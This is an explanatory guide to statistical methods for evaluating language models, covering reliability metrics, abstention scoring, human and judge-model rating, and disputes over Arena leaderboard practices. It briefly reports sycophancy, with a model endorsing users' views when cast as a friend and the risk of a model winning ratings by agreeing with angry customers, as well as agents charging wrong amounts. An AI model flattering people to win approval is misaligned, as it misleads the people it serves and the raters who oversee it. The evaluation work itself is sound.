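- α is the log-odds that a chosen reference model answers an average question correctly.
- β_i is how much better or worse model i is than the reference model.
- u_j is how easy question j is, with higher values for easier questions.
- N(0, σ_u²) is a normal distribution with mean zero, and its variance σ_u² measures how much the questions differ in difficulty.

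The statistical model is "mixed" because it has both a fixed effect, β_i, which is a separate number for each language model, and a random effect, u_j, which is drawn from a population of questions. To estimate generalized accuracy, the analyst averages p_ij over that population. The result can be quite different from the accuracy on a question of average difficulty. If α + β_i is 1.5 and σ_u is 2, the language model answers such a question correctly 82% of the time but averages about 71% over the population.

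Repeated runs make it possible to separate question difficulty from run-to-run variation. The variance of model i's answers is

Var_j(p_ij) + E_j[p_ij(1 − p_ij)],

where the first term is variation between questions and the second is the average variation between runs on the same question. A model that always gets 83% of questions right and always fails the rest has only the first kind. If it has an 83% chance on every question, it has only the second.

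NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, where a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Their results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' results.

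For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average, the mixed model and averages over repeated runs gave similar scores, but the simple average had the widest intervals and the mixed model had the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the usual standard error was too large because it includes uncertainty about which questions were chosen.

### What the model assumes, and when simple methods are enough

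The narrower intervals depend on the equation's additional assumptions that difficulty is normally distributed and that, apart from differences in overall ability, each question is equally hard for every model. Fine-tuning can easily break the second assumption. The retailer's first tuned model, for example, was better than the large model on delivery questions and much worse on dangerous goods. An analyst can add a term for each combination of model and question, but needs repeated runs to distinguish these effects from chance. Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes such terms, and others for prompt wording and temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Wang cautions that when answers vary a lot between runs, a few answers are not enough to estimate reliably how hard a question is.

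Both the simple average and the mixed model also assume that the cases represent the population of interest. If all 875 messages came from a quiet month, the interval would be narrow but would not apply to performance during the Christmas rush.

*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a set of slides recommending generalized linear models, calls Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic", which is too harsh for a comparison of two models. Miller's formulas already allow for pairing, groups and repeated runs, and NIST's own results confirm that the simple average gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. With several hundred independent messages and two candidates, the retailer can use paired differences, clustered by customer if necessary. A mixed model becomes worthwhile when the retailer has many models and repeated runs, or wants to find unusually hard or faulty questions.

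## Repeated runs, reworded inputs and rare failures

A model with a 90% pass rate may fail occasionally on every kind of message or repeatedly on the same few kinds. Evaluators need repeated runs to distinguish the two patterns.

### The chance that every run succeeds

Two measures summarise repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs on a case succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

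Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works. The retailer shows its staff a single draft, so pass@k would make its system look better than it is. If eight customers ask the same question in one morning, pass^8 is the chance that all eight drafts are acceptable.

Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on every message. Model B always succeeds on 80% of messages and succeeds half the time on the rest.

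| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Pass^8 | 43% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over three runs | 97% | 90% |

For A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For B it is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.80, because the hard messages almost never succeed eight times in a row.

Model B is usually easier to deploy. If its hard messages have something in common, such as a discount code on a returned item, the software can send them to staff, and B's drafts for the other messages will all be acceptable. With A, any draft might be unacceptable, so staff have to check them all. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University likewise argue that a team can fix failures that recur on the same tasks but not failures that change from run to run.

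B loses this advantage if nobody can recognise the hard messages in advance. A's scattered errors are also easier to outvote, as the last row of the table shows. Voting works for short fixed answers, such as the category of a message, but is hard to apply to free-text drafts.

To estimate the two measures, a team runs each case n times and counts the successes, c:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

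pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average when n is small. The team should calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first and raising 90% to the eighth power would give 43% for both models in the table.

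### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several other aspects of reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. An earlier round of testing, which Princeton University described to NIST, covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, where they dealt with airline customers. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. They also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task.

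| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary |
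| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
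| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, where they occur |

Outcome consistency is 0.64 for model A and 0.80 for model B. An agent that fails every task on every run scores a perfect 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Using only five runs also biases it slightly upward, because a task the agent completes half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so teams using the metric should follow the published version.

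The robustness ratios can hide new failures. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio stays at 1. The Brier score isn't fully independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all twelve metrics that way. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, but 0.75 if it succeeds half the time.

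Rabanser and colleagues' overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability. They left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would still score 0.99 for safety.

Over about two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often solved a task in some runs but not in others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording changed. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

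These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software set-up, and 26 tasks is a small sample. A judge model assessed the violations. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at the settings people use.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. By that standard, the retailer could use model A for drafts that staff read properly, but not for replies sent without staff reading them.

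### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Newer models are more accurate, but they still make occasional mistakes on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four that test the same skill but vary names, layout or other details. Each model attempted every task six times.

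The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single run. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four runs of each. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Part of the drop is expected, because any model that makes mistakes is less likely to succeed on all 16 tries than on one. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular questions. The leading models resemble model B in this respect. Their scores fell little when the same question was repeated four times, and they got all four right 93.8% to 97.5% of the time.

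However, the clusters are hard to predict. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A team that had tested only those three questions would have had no reason to send the fourth to a person.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the scores do not estimate error rates in everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the questions were finished, which makes the comparison fairer. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so they sometimes get these "easy" questions wrong. Nobody tested people on all four versions of a question.

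Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and the retailer's messages are mostly text. On text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. The reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, may matter more to the retailer. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Gemini 4 Neon's scores did not fall. A team that lowers the effort to save money should therefore repeat its reliability tests as well as its accuracy test.

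### Testing wording, order and format

The same benchmark shows how an average over different wordings can look reassuring even when individual cases are fragile. Among the 12 best models, the rate at which all four runs succeeded differed by at most 4.5 points between the original questions and their variants. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all four runs right on 89.2% of single questions and all 16 runs right on only 67.6% of families.

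Sensitivity to wording doesn't account for all of that gap. The variants may have different correct answers, and some are probably harder. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three variants together.

To test the effect of wording alone, the retailer can take 200 real messages and write several versions of each, including a terse one, one with typing errors and one buried in a long email. A model can also write the versions, as GPT-4o did for Rabanser and colleagues. Either way, a person should check that the correct reply has not changed, because a rewording can easily drop a condition.

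To test the effect of order, the retailer can shuffle the retrieved policy passages or the list of categories a model must choose from. Each item should appear equally often in each position. If accuracy is higher when the right category comes first, the model is partly responding to position.

Format tests change how the software presents the same information, for example by reordering or renaming database fields. Dates need care because 3/4 means 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States. If the new format is ambiguous, the test may have caused a wrong answer.

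Each test should change only one thing and include repeated runs of the original as a control. If the verdict on a draft changes for 4% of messages between two identical runs and for 11% between two wordings, rewording adds about seven points of variation. Without the control, the retailer would attribute all 11 points to the wording. The retailer should also report the share of messages whose drafts are acceptable in every version.

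### Knowing when not to answer

When a model would answer wrongly, it does less harm if it declines to answer, which is called abstention, or at least signals that it is unsure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out that most benchmarks reward guessing because they penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one.

Their benchmark, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines its "hallucination rate" as

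incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answered about 15 wrongly, not 59. The remaining ten are partly correct or unanswered.

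A model can have a low guessing rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly. It leads on net score despite this high guessing rate because it answers so many questions correctly.

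Suppliers may use the same name for different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 51%. A buyer needs to know the numerator and denominator of each rate. In October, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy for the models, so the increase from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the change in the test.

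The penalty for a wrong answer determines when guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. The net score sets the penalty L at 1, so answering still raises the expected score when the answer is 51% likely to be right. If an invented refund rule costs the retailer nine times as much as a correct draft saves, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

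The retailer's abstention test needs some questions that the retailer's documents do not answer, such as a query about a product it has never sold. The model should pass these to staff. The test also needs answerable questions, because a model that declines everything would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

If the system attaches a confidence score to each draft, the retailer should test both calibration and discrimination. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, so its scores don't help staff decide which drafts to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has clearly improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. They also found that faulty answer keys distort the results, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the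 key is wrong. Fine-tuning can make confidence scores less reliable, so the retailer has to test the tuned model.

Hedging in the text may also signal an error. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

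### Failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose the retailer tests 300 random messages and finds no dangerous advice in the drafts. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 test cases produces a dangerous reply, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out 1,000 dangerous replies in 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

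Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Showing that by random testing would take about 300,000 cases without a failure.

The calculation assumes that graders catch every failure. If they catch 80%, the limit for 300 cases with no detected failures rises to 1.25%. Running 30 messages ten times each is not equivalent to testing 300 cases, because the repeats give little information about other messages.

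Stratified sampling is much more efficient here. Suppose 0.5% of customers report a burning smell or something similar. If the retailer tests the model on 300 of these reports from its archive and finds no dangerous drafts, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous drafts is 1% of such reports, or about five in 100,000 messages overall. The test doesn't measure how often the model drafts dangerous replies to other kinds of message.

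### Stress tests and rates in use

A stress test uses cases that are likely to cause failures. The retailer might give the model two policy pages that contradict each other, make the order lookup time out, or write a message that starts like a routine complaint and ends with an unusual request. The last kind is useful because models sometimes answer the familiar version of a question. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the changed detail.

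The failure rate in a stress test differs from the rate in use because the team chose the cases for their difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues' 20% chance of a tool fault is probably far above what a working shop would tolerate. To estimate the rate in use, the retailer also needs to know how often the tested condition occurs. If 12% of drafts are unacceptable when the order lookup fails, and the lookup fails for 0.3% of messages, failed lookups lead to about 36 unacceptable drafts per 100,000 messages. This estimate holds only if the tested messages are typical of those that arrive when the lookup fails. It would not hold if an engineer had kept rewriting the messages until the model failed.

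Cases that once caused a failure make good regression tests, but they give an unfair comparison between models. If the retailer tests a new model only on messages that the old one failed, the old model will score near zero and the new one will almost certainly look better. The retailer should choose stress cases without regard to either model's results, or collect failures from both.

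## Scoring by human raters

A program can check whether a draft contains a date, but a person has to judge the retailer's main measure, which is whether the draft is correct and complete enough to prevent a second message.

### Setting up the task

The retailer should use its own experienced support staff to judge whether a draft is correct, because they know the refund policy. They need to see everything required to check the draft, including the customer's message, the order record and the relevant policy passage. Customers can judge whether a reply confuses them. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Prolific, are quick to hire but know neither the policy nor the customer's situation.

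Raters should not see which model wrote the text they are scoring, a precaution called blinding. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, with a description of that model, a stronger model or a weaker model. Before using their model, people who saw an overly generous description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those who saw an overly modest one (a difference of 0.66 standard deviations). After three tasks the gap was smaller but still there, even though the people who saw overly generous descriptions were using weaker models on average. The quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5, depended on the real model and not on the description.

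The position of an answer can also affect which one raters prefer. Arena is a website where people vote between two models' answers, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in one type of comparison favored the answer on the left. The retailer should therefore put each model's draft on the left half the time. Every rater should also score drafts from both models. If the strictest supervisor scored only the tuned model's drafts, that model would look worse than it is.

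### Separate scores or a choice between two

Raters can score each answer separately against written criteria or choose the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality. When lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against detailed criteria, the higher-level answer scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Each choice took a median of 1.9 minutes, and each scoring took 4.7 minutes.

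However, the better answers were also longer. In another 300 comparisons, the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to make it the longer one. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' preference above chance was associated with length, assuming that extra length helps an answer as much as brevity hurts it. If the same share applies to the full set, the choices would have matched the intended order about 56% of the time without the effect of length, which is close to the result for the criteria. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long.

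The retailer needs pass-or-fail marks because the better of two drafts may still break the policy. It can add pairwise choices when two models have similar pass rates. Raters should answer a separate question for each criterion, such as whether the refund date is right and whether the customer will know what happens next. In a single overall mark, a friendly tone can offset a wrong date.

### Measuring agreement

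At least two people should mark a sample of the drafts independently. Suppose two raters mark the same 200 drafts and each passes 180.

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| **First rater passes** | 166 | 14 |
| **First rater fails** | 14 | 6 |

They agree on 172 drafts, or 86%. But two people who each passed 90% of drafts at random would also agree often. They would both pass a draft 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters achieved:

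κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

Here p_o is observed agreement and p_e is chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can be very low despite high agreement. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%, yet kappa was −0.01. Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, was 0.89 for the same ratings. But AC1 models chance agreement differently, so it is not a drop-in replacement for kappa, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes.

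The retailer should look at the four counts as well as the coefficient. Of the 20 drafts that the first rater failed, the second failed only six. The raters agree about good drafts but rarely about bad ones, which the retailer is using them to find. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreement.

Correlation is a poor substitute for measures of agreement when raters use a numerical scale. If one rater always scores a point lower than the other, their scores correlate perfectly even though the two raters never give the same score.

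### Why raters disagree

Vague criteria are one cause of disagreement between raters. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers sorting scientific questions into categories agreed on only 41% to 44% of labels, with a kappa of 0.17. The researchers plan to use fewer labels, define each by conditions a reader can check, and require a minimum level of human agreement before testing any judge model. The retailer's marking criteria should be as easy to check as the requirements in its specification.

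Some raters are careless. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. All 41 had been paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, more than the $68.75 that local students had cost in a pilot. A short qualifying test or a few drafts with known answers mixed in with the rest can catch such raters earlier.

Raters may also disagree because they hold different values. One supervisor might think a long apology wastes the customer's time, while another thinks leaving it out is rude. Neither is making a mistake that more training could correct. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement among experts as something to study, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase it. The retailer can let the person responsible for the specification choose a house style, or report the disagreement and leave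 apology length out of the pass mark.

To tell these causes apart, the retailer can give raters some of the same drafts again a few weeks later. A rater who often contradicts earlier marks is probably careless or working from unclear criteria. If raters are consistent with themselves but not with one another, they are more likely applying different standards. The retailer can also check which drafts they disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of coding texts for political science and similar research, found that 165 crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts. Frequent disagreement on plain cases therefore suggests carelessness.

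The retailer can bring in a third person to settle the remaining disagreements. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) describes a strict version of this procedure for classifying research papers. Each of 32 annotators first had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test. Two then coded each paper, and a third settled any disagreement. Kappa was 0.87 for the main category before the third annotator's decisions. The retailer should likewise calculate agreement from the original marks, because discussion increases agreement even if it doesn't make the marks more accurate.

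### Experts and crowd workers

Raters can agree closely and still measure something other than what the team needs. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) reanalyzed ratings from SummEval, a 2021 collection of 1,600 news summaries by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

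One crowd worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowd was fairly consistent. But the crowd's average correlated at only 0.01 to 0.07 with the experts' average. Differences between the summarization systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than would be expected by chance. The crowd's scores depended more on which article was being summarized. A company using the crowd to choose a summarizer would have learned almost nothing about which system was better, even though the scores were reliable.

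These results don't prove that the experts were right. The procedures also differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, while the crowd rated in a single anonymous round. The experts' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second. The crowd's was 0.49, so the experts agreed slightly less than the crowd before they saw one another's scores.

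The raters are also a sample, so three different supervisors might give different results. The intervals calculated earlier for the retailer's pass rates reflect only the sampling of messages. If one supervisor scores the tuned model higher and the other two score the baseline higher, the retailer needs more raters, because adding hundreds of messages will not settle the comparison.

### What sways a rating

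Length can sway ratings even when responses are very short. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), systems answered with one to five emojis, and the number of emojis accounted for almost all the apparent difference in quality between systems. The retailer should therefore report the average length of each model's drafts and compare pass rates among drafts of similar length.

Surface features don't always have this effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduates compared pairs of answers that were identical except for an added marker. They rated 250 pairs for each of four kinds of marker, and their average ratings stayed within 0.30 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. However, the study used only three raters, all from one department, and the marker was probably easy to discount because the answers were otherwise identical.

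Flattery is harder to discount because it can feel like help. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. It more often endorsed the writer's view of events as a friend, and more often offered another view as a therapist. A majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The lay raters also found the versions about equally helpful. A retailer's model could get good ratings for agreeing with angry customers that the courier is dishonest.

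In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, changes in people's opinion of the model were associated with whether it had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident in working with it. How well they did on the tasks did not predict these changes.

Raters may also miss errors because checking a draft takes longer than forming an opinion of it. A supervisor can decide in ten seconds that a reply sounds right, but may need three minutes to compare its refund date with the order and the policy. Yang and colleagues suggest that their lawyers' quick choices relied partly on cues such as length. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers agreed only weakly about the behavior of AI assistants (an alpha of 0.32), and the researchers suspected limited knowledge or time. Neither study directly tested the effect of time. The retailer can test its own raters by putting a wrong date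 into 50 drafts and counting how many each rater catches. If raters catch only 35, the pass rate for ordinary drafts is probably too high.

Some raters have a language model do the rating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants reported using one for open-ended questions. The share may be lower for tasks that only require ticking a box. When a rater pastes drafts into a chatbot, the retailer pays human rates for a language model's opinion. This can also raise agreement between raters, since language models often agree with one another more than people do. Morabito and colleagues put a button on each task page that people could not see but automated browsers could detect. They combined this with attention checks and manual review, and replaced ten participants.

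### How a leaderboard turns votes into ranks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known ranking based on human preference. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one score and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. The software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, so a win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one.

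According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led the text ranking in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4. The difference is well within the margin of error. The model in twentieth place had 1482 points. Ignoring ties, the formula gives the leader about 54% of votes against that model, so the top twenty places can span a small difference in preference.

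*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that the assumption of one score per model does not hold, and linked the failure to how similar two models' answers are.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes on 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested several unreleased versions on Arena and could publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best result introduces the same selection bias as choosing the best of 16 checkpoints. The researchers demonstrated this bias by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

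Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test several versions. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by as much as 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the simulated versions varied. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

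Both sides are right about the identical copies. Chance easily explains the 17-point difference, but with intervals that wide, a company that published only the higher score would gain about six points on average. Arena's estimate of 11 points is also large compared with the gaps between top models, since only 13 points separated first and eighth place in September 2026.

Collecting new votes removes the luck from a score, but not the advantage a model gains from being adapted to the voters. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the Llama 4 version it entered was customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses a judge model and 500 fixed prompts, so the result does not show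 how much human votes would change.

Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. It now publishes a list of retired models, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that the score of a model tested before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and limit the number of versions, perhaps to three at a time.

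Arena also has a commercial interest in its relations with developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, at its current rate, Arena earns about $100 million a year from selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. This strengthens the case for publishing private results, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

### From preference to correctness and usefulness

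A human rating shows what the raters preferred or accepted, given the information, instructions and time they had. An Arena score therefore shows which answers Arena's visitors preferred for their own requests. The retailer's customers may want something else, and they have no second draft to compare.

The retailer should treat ratings as evidence of correctness only if raters check each draft against the order and the policy, and it has an estimate of how many errors they miss. It should also have someone recheck a random sample of the drafts that passed, because third reviewers who see only disputed drafts won't see the ones that both raters wrongly passed.

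Judging usefulness requires evidence about what happens after the rating. Since June 2026, Arena has run a separate leaderboard for agents that uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. The retailer can record whether staff send a draft, how much they edit it and whether the customer writes back. In Alibaba's first trial, customers' ratings rose while repeat contacts hardly changed, so a high rating isn't enough to show that a problem was solved.

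The retailer can test its ratings by having staff mark drafts that colleagues sent unchanged last month, without telling them which customers wrote again. It should then compare marks with repeat contacts within each type of request, because easy questions tend to produce both good marks and few repeat contacts. If drafts that passed led to as many second messages as drafts that failed, the ratings aren't measuring what the retailer wants, and it needs to rewrite the criteria before using them to choose a model.

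## Scoring by judge models

A supervisor who spends three minutes on each draft needs about two working weeks to mark 1,500 drafts. A judge model can mark them within an hour, so the retailer could rescore both candidates after every change to a prompt. But the retailer wants to know what its supervisors would have decided, so it has to measure how often the judge and the supervisors disagree, and whether they disagree more often on one candidate than on the other.

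### Building a judge

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends using ordinary code instead of a judge model wherever code can do the job. For example, a short program can compare the refund date in a draft with the order record. For other checks, *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, answering only pass or fail. One of the retailer's judges might check whether the draft promises anything that the policy does not allow, and another whether it explains what will happen next. If the verdict of such a narrow judge differs from a supervisor's, the team can usually find out why, which is much harder with a judge of "overall quality".

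The judge needs the same material as a human rater. Anthropic also suggests letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The retailer should pass drafts marked "Unknown" to a person and still count them in the score, since leaving them out would probably remove the hardest cases.

Next, a trusted expert labels 100 to 200 drafts for each type of failure. *AI Evals* suggests using 10% to 20% of them as examples in the judge's prompt and splitting the rest equally into a development set and a test set. The team studies where the judge and the expert disagree on the development set, revises the prompt, and uses the test set once, at the end. Each set should ideally contain 30 to 50 passes and as many failures. That is enough to reject a poor judge but not to measure a good one precisely. If a judge catches 38 of 40 bad drafts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true catch rate runs from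 83% to 99%.

The retailer should then fix the judge's model version, prompt and settings, because changing any of them can change the scores even if the drafts stay the same. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a team can run a new judge on drafts that people have already labelled, but generally needs new human labels after replacing the model that writes the drafts, because the old labels don't show how the judge treats the new model's drafts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, an earlier guide, also advises using fresh data at periodic reviews, even if nobody has changed anything.

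### Errors that judges make

Judges that compare two answers often favour the one presented first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, presented each pair in both orders. The judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 18.9% of English pairs, and whichever came second for 2.2%. A team can run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, or avoid the problem by scoring each answer separately.

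Judge models differ in how much they favour longer answers. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o-mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, but two smaller models favoured them slightly less than people did. These are all old or small models, so a team using a current one has to measure that model's bias.

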